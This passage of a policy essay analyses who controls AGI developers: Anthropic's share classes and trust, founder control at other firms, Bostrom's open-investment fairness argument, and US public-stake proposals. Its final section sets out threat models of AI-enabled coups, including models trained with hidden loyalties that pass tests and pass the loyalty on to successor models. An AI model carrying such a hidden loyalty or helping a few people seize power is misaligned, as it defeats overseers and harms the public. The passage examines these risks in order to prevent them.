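The trust's majority is also less secure than four seats out of seven suggests. For one particular seat of the four, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's appointment of a director, or its removal of one without an accusation of misconduct, and let the employees vote on the decision, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by TechCrunch. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent directors but exempts companies in which one holder controls the board, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, explains.

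Suppose the three directors the founders chose want to release a model, three of the trust's four directors want to delay it, and the fourth sides with the founders. The trustees could try to replace that director. But if the committee objected and the employees voted against the trustees, the director would stay and the founders' side would keep its four-to-three majority. Mowshowitz (2026) probably means this when he says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders couldn't be sure of winning, since Daniela Amodei is only one member of the committee and employees might back the trustees.

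Anthropic's employees would vote with Class E shares, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes as carrying tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. These votes would formally give employees a small part of the power that OpenAI's staff had informally in 2023, though Anthropic's staff own shares too and may put the company's value first.

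In late October, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, so the trust had chosen only three of the six directors in office. Under the pre-listing charter, the chief executive broke ties.

Under Delaware's usual rules, a merger needs approval from the directors and then from holders of a majority of the votes. The trust's directors could therefore block a sale of the company if they stayed united, and so could the founders. Public shareholders could not, because all the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote and can't elect a single director against the founders' wishes. A hostile takeover is close to impossible for the same reason. To block a sale that the founders and the board both wanted, Class A holders would need a separate vote, which Delaware normally gives a class only when the company wants to change its charter in a way that damages that class's rights.

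It's less clear who could take away the trust's powers. loops didn't find the shareholders' "kill switch" in the company's charter from before the listing. That charter let the company convert the trust's share into ordinary shares only if the trust and supermajorities of several other share classes agreed. Any override would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public when loops wrote in October.

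Class F may have changed who can abolish the trust. If the agreement requires 75% of all votes and counts the Class F share, nobody could abolish the trust without the founders, and the founders could abolish it with the support of about half of the Class A votes. If the requirement is 85%, they would need about 70% of Class A. If the agreement counts only Class A shares, outside investors might still be able to remove the trust over the founders' objections. The voting rule therefore determines whether the founders protect the trust from investors or could join with investors against it.

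### When founders disagree or leave

The seven founders who share Class F are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide how to use it by majority, so four people are enough, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't a member.

If the founders can't form a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A proposal with the support of 60% of Class A would also get 60% of Class F, and would pass. This is the main way the public could decide something while Class F exists. But seven founders voting yes or no always produce a majority unless someone abstains, so the rule will matter mostly after one founder has left, when the other six could split three to three.

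Class F ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the original seven members for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the remaining members can use it. If only three were left, two people could control 50.1% of the vote in what might by then be the world's most powerful company.

After Class F ends, Class A holders would elect the three directors whom the founders elect now. They could do so only gradually, because the board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Companies used to adopt staggered terms to make hostile takeovers harder, and most large American companies have given them up. The trust would still choose the other four directors, so even in the long run public shareholders can expect to elect at most three of the seven.

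Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he describes it as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The public can't vote out the trust's members, who in October were the head of a global health charity, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist.

### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Founders also control the other big listed developers. Alphabet and Meta, like SpaceX, have a class of shares with ten votes each, and Alphabet has another class with no votes. Alphabet and Meta reported in their 2025 filings that their founders still had a majority of the votes.

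| Company | Who controls the general vote | Their votes | Directors they can elect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SpaceX** | Elon Musk | About 82.4% | All |
| **Meta** | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% | All |
| **Alphabet** | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | A little over half | All |
| **Anthropic** | Seven co-founders, by majority | 50.1% through Class F | Three of seven |

Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes although he owns less than 15% of the company. Neither Page nor Brin has a majority of Alphabet's votes alone, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders could decide the vote.

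Anthropic's founders can't choose most of the board, an important weakness compared with the others, but their voting power depends less on keeping their shares. At Alphabet and Meta, high-vote shares generally become ordinary ones when a founder sells them, so a founder who keeps selling eventually loses control. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* traces Anthropic's design to the software company Palantir, whose three founders can keep just under half the votes as long as they hold a small minimum stake.

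Unequal votes have become common among newly listed companies. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, it was 15 out of 31. One year is a small sample, but it suggests that founders of a promising technology company can often keep control if they want to. The other 16 technology companies listed with a single class of shares, which Microsoft, which also develops AI, has long had.

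Open global investment has a serious problem. Founders may find it easiest to refuse outside scrutiny at the companies that most need it, because investors are so eager to buy shares in those companies that they will accept almost any terms.

### The argument over founder control

The usual defence of founder control is that stock market investors are impatient. If Anthropic delayed a model for six months because it had failed a safety test, its share price might fall by a third. If each share carried one vote, a hedge fund could then buy a large stake, promise to release the model and ask the other shareholders to elect its candidates to the board. With the founders in control, as they are at Anthropic, the fund would lose. In its prospectus, the company calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

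Journalism has an older precedent for this. The family that controls The New York Times elects most of the newspaper's board through a special class of shares, and public shareholders elect the rest. Many readers are probably glad that this arrangement prevents a hedge fund from taking over the newsroom.

Ritter's figures also offer some evidence that founder control doesn't always harm investors. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class have lagged by 2.4 points. But the figures don't show that founder control caused the better returns, since founders of the most promising companies have the most bargaining power to keep control. They also don't measure whether the companies were good for anyone except their shareholders.

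The defence doesn't fully apply to Anthropic, because the trust already elected a majority of the board, so a hedge fund couldn't have taken over the company anyway. Class F adds control of the other three seats, of shareholder resolutions and of any sale, and perhaps a veto over abolishing the trust. Control of a sale and the veto could well protect the mission. It's harder to see why the mission requires founders to control all three seats rather than leave at least one to outside shareholders, who would still be in the minority.

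Founder control also can't protect a company from its need for money. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic estimates that the listing and the private sale left it with about $117 billion, so it has some time. If it has to raise more later, even investors without a vote could refuse to buy. Their refusal would push the company towards whatever earns money soonest, which is the pressure founder control is supposed to resist.

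The main objection is that nobody outside can correct the founders' mistakes. If a founder is too optimistic about a dangerous system, shareholders can't overrule them, however many see the danger. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the law professor Ann Lipton, who says the trust and the founders have the real governing power, so people can only decide whether to trust them to balance society's interests.

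The trust is the best answer to this objection, but a limited one. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can only choose directors, give advice and wait for those directors to act. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, calls relying on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also found no explicit rule that managers must defer to the board over whether to release a dangerous model.

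Many public shareholders would probably want Anthropic to move faster, as both sides tend to assume. But a pension fund that owns part of nearly every large company would lose much more from an AI disaster than it could gain from one developer's early release. If shareholders like that wanted Anthropic to slow down and the founders didn't, the rules that limit impatient investors' influence would also limit theirs.

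### What would settle the question

The critics are right about formal control at Anthropic. As long as the founders agree with each other, Class A shareholders can't elect a director, force a sale or remove a trustee. But shareholders can also influence a company by complaining in public or selling their shares, and the record at Meta suggests this sometimes works.

In 2019 Meta's outside shareholders cast around two thirds of their votes to replace Zuckerberg as chairman with someone independent. He voted against the proposal and kept the job. In 2022 Meta's share price fell by nearly two thirds as it spent heavily on virtual reality. The investment firm Altimeter Capital published a letter asking Meta to cut its staff and limit this spending, and the following month Meta laid off 11,000 people. Its advertising income was also falling, so it might have made the layoffs anyway. Its losses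 on virtual reality, which Zuckerberg cared about most, grew the next year.

The Meta case suggests that a falling share price can get a founder to save money but is much less likely to make him give up a project he believes in. The people who run AGI companies clearly believe in building AGI, so a falling share price may do little to stop them. This is an inference from a different business, since no leading AI developer has yet had a public fight with its shareholders over whether to build or release a particular system.

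A real test would need a decision on which the founders and most outside shareholders openly disagreed. American companies must publish the results of shareholder votes within days, so anyone can subtract the founders' votes and see how the others voted. If most Class A holders voted for independent safety audits, and Anthropic introduced them despite the founders' initial opposition, that would be good evidence that public shareholders matter. If companies repeatedly ignored such majorities, the critics' case would be much stronger. Microsoft would be a useful comparison, because its shareholders could replace the board. If they had no more effect on its AI work than Meta's shareholders have had on Zuckerberg, unequal voting rights would be only part of the problem.

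Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes a test of the opposite danger: whether Anthropic can still pause a release after missing a revenue target. If it missed a target and still held back a profitable model, that would support the claim that its structure protects the mission, provided that the safety problem was real and competitors weren't holding back similar models for their own reasons. If it released the model despite objections from the trust's directors, neither the public nor the trust would have been able to stop the founders.

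## Whose interests each model represents

A shareholder who can't outvote the founders still has a claim on the profits and can complain at the annual meeting. Most of the world's people would have neither under a US government project. Bostrom therefore concludes that a company open to investors everywhere would arguably be fairer and more representative than a project that one country owns and controls.

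### The argument step by step

His argument has five steps:

1. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people, so a US government project would exclude the other 95.8%. It would also exclude countries that produce 74% of the world's economic output, or 85% after adjusting for differences in prices.
2. Even if every American had an equal stake in the project, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.96. This is a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything.
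3. The Gini coefficient of global wealth is about 0.89. Share ownership is more concentrated than wealth in general, so its coefficient is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.
4. If anyone in the world could buy shares in an AGI company, its ownership would be about as unequal as share ownership generally.
5. Open investment would therefore spread both money and influence less unequally than a US project.

Bostrom thinks the second step is generous to the national project, because if the project slipped out of democratic control, Americans might not have equal stakes in it or any real influence over it.

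The figure of 0.96 is easy to derive. Line up everyone in the world from the smallest stake to the largest, and plot the running total of what they own. This line is called the Lorenz curve. If *B* is the area under it, the Gini coefficient is

*G* = 1 − 2*B*

Under the US project, the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 100%. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so *B* is 0.021 and *G* is 0.958. In general, if a fraction *p* of the world's people own everything in equal shares, *G* is 1 − *p*.

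| Who holds equal stakes | Part of world population | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone** | 100% | 0 |
| **Every citizen of China** | About 17% | 0.83 |
| **Every American** | 4.2% | 0.96 |
| **Ten people** | Almost none | Almost 1 |

The figure for China is a reason to be careful with this measure. If Chinese citizens had equal stakes in a Chinese government project, the project would score better than open global investment, although few people elsewhere would feel that it represented them. The coefficient depends on how many people have a stake and how large each stake is, not on whether the owners can do anything with their stakes or whether anyone considers the interests of people without a stake.

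### How unequal share ownership is

The wealth figure of 0.89 comes from a 2022 Credit Suisse report and still looks about right. In the World Inequality Lab's latest estimates, from late 2025, the richest tenth of people own about three quarters of the world's wealth and the poorer half own about 2%, almost the same as four years earlier. Credit Suisse counted only adults, while the 4.2% for Americans includes children. Americans make up a slightly larger share of the world's adults than of its total population, so counting only adults would put the figure for the US project at about 0.95, which makes little difference.

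The estimate for shares is much weaker. Bostrom says standard databases don't measure worldwide share ownership precisely, and he bases his estimate on the United States, where the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but only about 35% of all wealth. He then adds a few hundredths to the coefficient for wealth. But far more people have some wealth, such as a house, a field or a bank account, than have any shares. If a fraction *q* of the world's people own shares, and the coefficient among those owners is *H*, the coefficient for the whole world is

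*G* = 1 − *q*(1 − *H*)

| People who own any shares | *G* if *H* is 0.6 | *G* if *H* is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **10% of the world** | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| **20%** | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| **40%** | 0.84 | 0.92 |

In the United States, about six in ten adults own shares, including through funds and pensions, and the richest tenth hold nearly nine tenths of the total. That puts *H* at about 0.8 among American owners. It is probably no lower among owners worldwide, because differences between countries add to the inequality. At 0.8, about 1.7 billion people would have to own shares for open investment to be more equal than the US project. To reach Bostrom's range, at least 40% of the world's people, including children, would have to own shares. The third step is therefore doubtful, and open investment may be only about as equal as the US project if money is all that counts.

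This doesn't help the national project much, because its own score assumes that Americans would benefit equally, which nobody expects. They wouldn't if the US government spent the profits on the armed forces or on tax cuts for people with high incomes. Open investment would still reach more countries, which Bostrom considers an advantage in itself.

He argues that taxes would increase open investment's advantage, because governments would tax the company's profits and its shareholders' dividends and gains, and spend the money on people who own no shares. This is a good point, but most of the money would go to rich countries. The US government takes 21% of company profits in federal tax and withholds up to 30% of dividends paid to foreigners. It would presumably spend this revenue mainly on Americans, as it would the profits of a national project. Kenya could tax its residents' dividends,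 but few Kenyans would receive any.

Competition might do more for people without shares. Bostrom expects that if several companies sold similar systems, they would compete away much of the profit and customers would get cheap AI. A clinic in Nairobi could benefit from this without owning shares. But it would benefit just as much if the companies were privately held, so this is an argument for having several companies, whoever owns them.

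### Money and votes

The fifth step wrongly assumes that money and influence always come together. A nurse in Ohio and a billionaire each have one vote for president by right, but their votes in AGI Corp would depend on how many shares they could afford. If she owned $1,000 of ordinary shares and he owned $10 billion, he would have ten million times as many votes. A national project would give her a more equal say, although she would have to express it through elections that also decide issues such as taxes and abortion.

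A teacher in Nairobi would have no vote under a US project. If he bought $100 of shares in a $10 trillion company, he would have a hundred-billionth of the votes. That is technically an improvement, but his votes would never change a result. The foreigners who would gain real influence are very wealthy investors, mostly families, pension funds and states.

Bostrom's comparison also leaves out part of the American government's influence. Under open global investment, the US government would still regulate the company, so Americans would have influence both as voters and as shareholders. Foreigners would have only their shares and whatever rules their own governments could impose at home. A fair comparison would count the host government's power in both models.

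A more serious difficulty is that a voter's control isn't proportional to their share of the votes. Suppose one founder held 50.1% of the votes in an AGI company, and everyone else on Earth had an equal part of the remaining 49.9%. The Gini coefficient of votes would be about 0.50, far lower than for any realistic proposal, but the founder would win every vote. Political scientists therefore measure a voter's power by how often that voter could change the result. By that measure the founder would have all the power, so the Gini coefficient of control would be almost exactly 1.

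The same would be true if a president and a few officials made the decisions in a national project, or a chief executive and a few directors made them in a private company. Even giving every person an equal share would bring the coefficient for control to 0 only if the shares carried votes and nobody held a special class of shares. Open investment can spread control only at a company without a controlling founder or group of founders, and Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic all have one.

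Bostrom would reply that critics should compare his model with realistic alternatives. He says people in poor countries would plausibly have even less influence over a US government project or a privately held American company. That is true, but it shows only that open investment is slightly less bad for them. Someone who cares mainly about the world's poor might reasonably put more effort into taxes, aid and rules on access to AI than into the choice of owner.

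### People who own no shares

Most people in the world own no shares, and many couldn't buy any even if a broker in their country offered them. Under open investment, they would depend on the governments, charities and religious organisations that Bostrom hopes will buy shares on their behalf. He suggests these bodies could use their own democratic procedures to decide how to vote. He also points out that it's easier for a pension fund or a state fund to buy shares than for a government to take back its money and spend it on a national project. Some of the proposals he cites would have governments borrow to invest in AI.

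Cost is a serious obstacle to governments representing their people as shareholders, especially where people most need that representation. If AGI Corp were worth $10 trillion, Kenya would have to spend about $70 billion to buy a stake proportional to its population. That is roughly half its annual GDP, for shares that might fall by 60%. A government that waited until AGI was certain to succeed would pay much more. Norway, by contrast, could buy its stake with a tiny fraction of its oil fund.

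Another worry is that public money would speed up AI development. One commenter on Bostrom's paper proposed that countries buy shares of listed companies only from other investors, so that the companies receive none of the money. This would address much of the worry in a large and active market, but a country that bought enough shares to raise the price would still make it cheaper for the company to raise money later.

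Bostrom adds that the company itself might want governments and public funds among its owners, because people who feel excluded could come to resent an entirely private AGI company. To avoid this, its directors might offer some tools free or at cost, support scientific research, or pay for education in poor countries, even if they cared only about profit. But a company that helps people in order to protect its reputation will probably help those who can damage it most, such as voters in the host country.

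### People who own shares through a fund

Many people who own shares don't vote them. A saver in an index fund owns a small part of thousands of companies, and the fund's manager normally casts the votes. According to 2017 research cited by Bostrom, three managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together control about 25% of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500.

He compares this with representative democracy, in which citizens also choose someone to decide for them. The comparison is only partly convincing. Candidates tell voters what they would do, and every vote counts equally. Savers usually choose a fund for its fees and returns, or their employer chooses it for them, and few know how it votes. A saver who disagrees can move her money, but a manager will notice losing a billion-dollar client much sooner than losing one with $5,000.

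Some funds offer pass-through voting, which lets investors decide how to vote their own share. In his comment on the paper, Wei Dai described how this could have mattered at Anthropic. He turned down a chance to invest early through a separate company that pooled several people's money, and whose manager would have held the voting rights. Dai didn't know the manager as someone very concerned about AI safety. Anthropic said that start-ups commonly arrange investments this way. Dai thought that was probably correct, but it worried him that a company inviting people who cared about safety to invest hadn't offered them votes.

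### People who aren't born yet

If AGI changes the world permanently, it will affect future generations more than anyone alive in 2026. People not yet born can't vote or buy shares, so neither a national project nor open investment gives them a direct voice.

Shareholders care somewhat about the future because a company's value depends on its expected future profits, but they discount distant profits heavily. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $1,000 in a century is worth less than $8 today. Shareholders also have no financial reason to care about harm to future people unless it reduces profits. Politicians usually think even less far ahead, though a constitution can bind them to some long-term duties, and state funds such as Norway's save explicitly for later generations.

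On paper, a private company with a public mission seems to represent future people best, but in practice that representation is weak. The OpenAI Foundation's duty to humanity can include people born in 2100, and its directors don't have to win an election or keep a share price up. But future people can't complain if the directors neglect that duty, so they would depend on an attorney general to enforce it.

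### Foreign states that already own AI companies

Several foreign governments have bought stakes in leading American AI developers. Singapore's state fund GIC was one of the two main investors in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round of February 2026. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, also took part, having already invested in OpenAI and xAI. Qatar's state fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Oman's has invested in xAI. When SpaceX bought xAI, xAI's investors received SpaceX shares. The best-known Asian investor in OpenAI is SoftBank, a private-sector Japanese company. Norway's state fund owns more than 1% of many of the world's large listed companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

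These stakes give the funds money but very little control.

| Company | State investors | What their votes can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Alphabet and Meta** | Norway, among others | Ordinary shares carry one vote each, but the founders hold a majority |
| **SpaceX, including xAI** | Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Oman, through xAI | Musk can outvote everyone else |
| **Anthropic** | Singapore, Abu Dhabi and Qatar | Class A shares carry votes, but all of them together have at most 49.9% |
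| **OpenAI** | Abu Dhabi | The Foundation, not the investors, appoints the directors |

At least one state has bought a stake in an AI company without getting voting rights. In 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its non-voting shares in Anthropic, and the largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state funds.

Bostrom notes that the US government can also restrict foreign owners of companies that work on defence by blocking a purchase, capping foreign ownership, or limiting foreign investors' votes and access to information. If it treated an AGI company like a weapons maker, foreign shareholders might keep their shares and profits but lose their say in how the company is run. They would then have much less representation than his model is meant to give them.

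A state can also gain influence by controlling something AI companies need. Abu Dhabi has cheap energy, land and money for data centres, and its technology company G42 is building a large computing campus with OpenAI. A company that depends on a supplier has to listen to it, as OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft showed in 2023. Most poor countries don't control anything AI companies need, so this again leaves them out.

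It's also unclear whom these funds represent. Norwegians elect the parliament that sets their fund's rules, and the fund publishes how it will vote before each shareholder meeting. Ruling families control the funds of Abu Dhabi and Qatar, where most residents are foreign workers with no political rights. In July 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a leaked memo that taking money from Gulf states would probably enrich dictators. He disliked this but thought it would be hard to stay at the frontier without their capital. A Gulf fund that voted its shares in an AGI company might give a few rulers more influence without giving the region's people any say.

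### Proposals for public ownership in the United States

In 2026, American politicians and executives discussed another way to include people who own no shares. The government would hold part of each large AI company for the public, and private shareholders would keep the rest. The size of the government's stake differs greatly between proposals.

#### Sanders's 50% levy

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. According to his office's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax, in shares, equal to 50% of its equity. New companies would pay when they reached that size. Companies with other businesses, such as Google with its advertising, would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work, so that the public received a stake only in the AI work.

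The shares would go to a fund in the Treasury managed by a seven-member commission. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. One seat would go to a labour representative, one to an expert on AI safety, and others to people representing privacy and public safety. The commission would use its votes to block decisions that harmed Americans and to push for ones that helped them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, the government would also get seats on the companies' boards.

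Half the equity wouldn't necessarily bring half the votes. The summary says companies must hand over their shares in exact proportion to those outstanding, which suggests half of each class. At SpaceX, the fund would then have 50% of the votes, and Musk's share of them would fall from 82.4% to 41.2%. But if high-vote shares converted to ordinary shares when transferred, as they generally do at Alphabet and Meta, the fund would have only about a fifth of SpaceX's votes and Musk would keep roughly two thirds. At Anthropic, where one special share holds 50.1% of the general vote, it isn't clear what half of that class would be.

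The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the fund would initially be worth $7 trillion, enough to pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Fast-growing companies often pay small dividends or none, so the commission might have to sell shares to raise the money. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, its 50% stake would fall to about 30% after ten years. Unless the commission found another source of income, the public would be giving up votes in the companies in return for cash.

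The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that the government would bring the same agenda to every AI company's board. US antitrust law forbids one person from being a director of two competing companies, partly to stop the companies from coordinating. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the government's representatives have the same goals. Someone worried about an AI race might see a shared agenda as an advantage, because a commission with votes in every company could ask all of them to slow down together, although the ban on coordination might prevent this.

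Foreigners would get nothing from the fund, and foreign shareholders would lose half of their holdings, as American shareholders would. This fits badly with Sanders's argument that the public deserves a stake because AI is based on "the collective knowledge of humanity". Much of the writing, music and photography that companies used for training came from people outside the United States. If the fund paid its 5% to everyone in the world, each person would receive about $43 a year, which would help far more in the poorest countries than in the United States.

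Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Congress under Republican control. PYMNTS's *Congress Weighs Public Stake in AI's Potential Wealth Boom* later described it as one model for giving the public a share in AI wealth. Sanders will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027. The Congressional Research Service says AI companies or their shareholders might also challenge such a law as unconstitutional.

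#### Altman's 5%

Sam Altman first suggested public stakes in AI companies to Trump in early 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune (2026) separately reported that after Sanders announced his plan, Altman told him in a private meeting that he too wanted the public to have equity but couldn't support 50%. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI might give the US government a 5% stake. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, this would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, or roughly $125 for each American.

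Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give up similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic hadn't indicated they would, and the plan might need an act of Congress. The reported terms didn't specify who would hold the shares or whether the shares would carry votes. Even with ordinary votes, a 5% stake would give the government little power over OpenAI, because the Foundation appoints its directors.

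Axios pointed out that the stake would still give the government a financial interest when it decided whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The proposal became public days after the government delayed the release of GPT-5.6. A small stake without votes could therefore leave the public worse represented, because it would give officials a reason to use their existing powers less without giving them any new power over the company.

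#### Trump's partnership

Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution", he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that supporters in the industry had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%. The handover of shares would be nominally voluntary.

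Trump's advisers disagreed about who should hold the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, according to Mueller (2026), in *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies*. Bessent's plan would give a financial stake to people too young to vote. But the law now limits these accounts to funds that follow broad share indexes, so Congress would probably have to change it. A child with a few AI shares would also have no more control than any other small investor.

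The administration's earlier purchases suggest what a partnership might look like. In 2025 it turned grants to the chipmaker Intel into a 10% stake, took no board seat and agreed to vote with the company's directors on most matters. It has since announced deals with more than two dozen companies. Wilkins and Tucker support public ownership, but in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) they complain that public debate played little or no part in these deals. They care most about whether the public will get a meaningful say in what AI companies do.

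Citizens also struggle to follow the government's investments. According to Fortune (2026), some of the companies are private and file no accounts with the stock market regulator, and federal budget rules are mostly designed for grants and loans. The Intel deal also removed the government's rights under the earlier grant to take back money or share profits. Government ownership does little to represent the public if people can't see which shares officials hold for them or how officials vote those shares.

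Semafor's reporter thought a government stake in AI companies would probably never materialise, though she didn't expect Trump to give up soon.

| | Sanders's bill | Altman's 5% | Trump's partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Holder** | A Treasury fund under a seven-member commission | Undecided; perhaps Trump Accounts | Undecided; Trump Accounts or a sovereign wealth fund |
| **Votes and board seats** | Both | Not specified | Not specified; at Intel, no board seat and little use of votes |
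| **Payments to Americans** | 5% of the fund's value each year, part of it in cash | Not specified | Possibly dividends to households, or shares for children |
| **Payments to non-Americans** | None | None proposed | None proposed |
| **Stage reached** | Introduced in June 2026; lapses in January 2027 unless passed | Very preliminary talks in July 2026 | Discussed in June 2026, with no agreed structure |

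All three would spread the gains from AI more widely among Americans, and Sanders's bill could also give their representatives real power over the companies. None of them would help the other 95.8% of the world's people. OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested public wealth funds, but *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes OpenAI as promising a stake to "every citizen" and Anthropic as proposing "national" funds. A country without a large AI company would have to buy shares abroad to have anything to put in such a fund.

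## Which model makes it easiest for a few people to seize power

People left out of an AGI project can still press for a better deal later, unless someone uses the AGI to take over the government first. A president, a general or the head of an AI company might try. How easily they could succeed depends partly on who owns the project, and perhaps more on how many projects there are.

### Why a coup normally needs many people

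A coup is an illegal seizure of state power, usually by soldiers or officials. A general who attempts one needs officers to pass on his orders, soldiers to carry them out and civil servants to keep the country running afterwards. Each of them has to guess what the others will do. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research that treats coups as a coordination problem, where visible signs that the plotters are in control affect whether military units obey. In an established democracy, most soldiers expect their colleagues to refuse, so they refuse too.

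Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader wouldn't have to persuade people to do it. The leader wouldn't need to automate the whole army either, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are describing AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons design, and they think a company could afford to run millions of copies of it by 2030.

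The simplest danger is AI that openly obeys one person. A president legally commands the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to ask that military AI follow his orders. In a crisis, the developers might deliver that AI without deciding how it should respond to illegal orders.

A hidden loyalty would be harder to stop. Nobody can simply read a model's aims from the numbers it consists of, so people judge it mostly by its behaviour. Someone who controlled the training could build a model that passed every test but served one person when it mattered. Researchers have already trained simple "sleeper agents", models that hide an aim until the right moment. In 2025 Forethought judged that doing this to a major AI product unnoticed would be very difficult, because it would take a lot of technical work that colleagues would see.

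That protection lasts only while people do the research. If AI systems that obeyed the chief executive did it instead, he could tell them to make the next generation of models loyal to him, and those models would do the same to the generation after. The army might eventually buy a descendant of these models without any human but him knowing about the loyalty.

The last danger is that a few people keep the best AI for themselves. They would have better advice, better cyber capabilities and faster research than anyone trying to stop them, including the auditors looking for hidden loyalties.

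This is a forecast about AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, and nobody is known to have tried such a coup. But the argument doesn't depend on AI escaping human control, because a system that does exactly what its owner wants would be very useful to someone plotting a coup.

A president might not need a coup to seize power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* notes that democracies now decline more often through elected leaders expanding their own powers than through coups. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a president could enforce tax or licensing laws much more strictly against his opponents, and each case might look lawful.

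### One project or several

Davidson and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the AGI work of the United States and its allies would concentrate power by three routes.

The merged project would have no Western competitors. It would gain their resources, and the rest of society would lose the people best able and most motivated to expose its misconduct. Society would also lose a technical safeguard, because with several developers, a government could use one company's AI to monitor another's, and a hidden loyalty in one system might not be enough to seize power.

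People outside the project would also have less access to advanced AI, because a monopoly can keep its best systems to itself, while a company with competitors has to sell them fairly soon or lose customers. According to *All Watched Over* (2026), access is already narrowing somewhat, because the United States is falling behind on models that anyone can download and closed models face increasing restrictions.

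Finally, the project would be closer to the executive. A president has limited time, so he can be much more involved in one project than in five. The project would gain some of the state's resources, and the two would stop being independent centres of power.

Only the last route depends much on who owns the project.

| | National project | One regulated AGI company | Several AGI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
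| **Domestic competitors who could expose misconduct** | None | None | Yes, while their systems are of similar strength |
| **Who decides on outside access** | The government | The company, within the government's rules | Each company, under pressure to sell |
| **Independence from the president** | Very little | Some, less in a close partnership | Most |

A private or globally owned company that bought all its competitors would pose much the same risk of a seizure of power as a national project. How well Bostrom's model protects against this depends heavily on whether there is one company or several.

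Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They say this is very uncertain, and that how well a project is designed matters much more than whether there is one or several. A single project might reduce racing between companies and be harder to steal from. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field put it. Someone who put it at 50% could agree with everything they say about power and still want one careful project.

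They suggest limiting a single project to training and safety testing, while many companies adapt its models and sell access. In its later work on coups, Forethought adds oversight by legislators, courts and ideally allied countries, and prefers a public-private partnership to nationalisation. These would be real improvements, but Davidson and Hadshar point out that such rules are only policy, which a very powerful project could abandon. By contrast, a company that stops selling its best product immediately loses money to its competitors.

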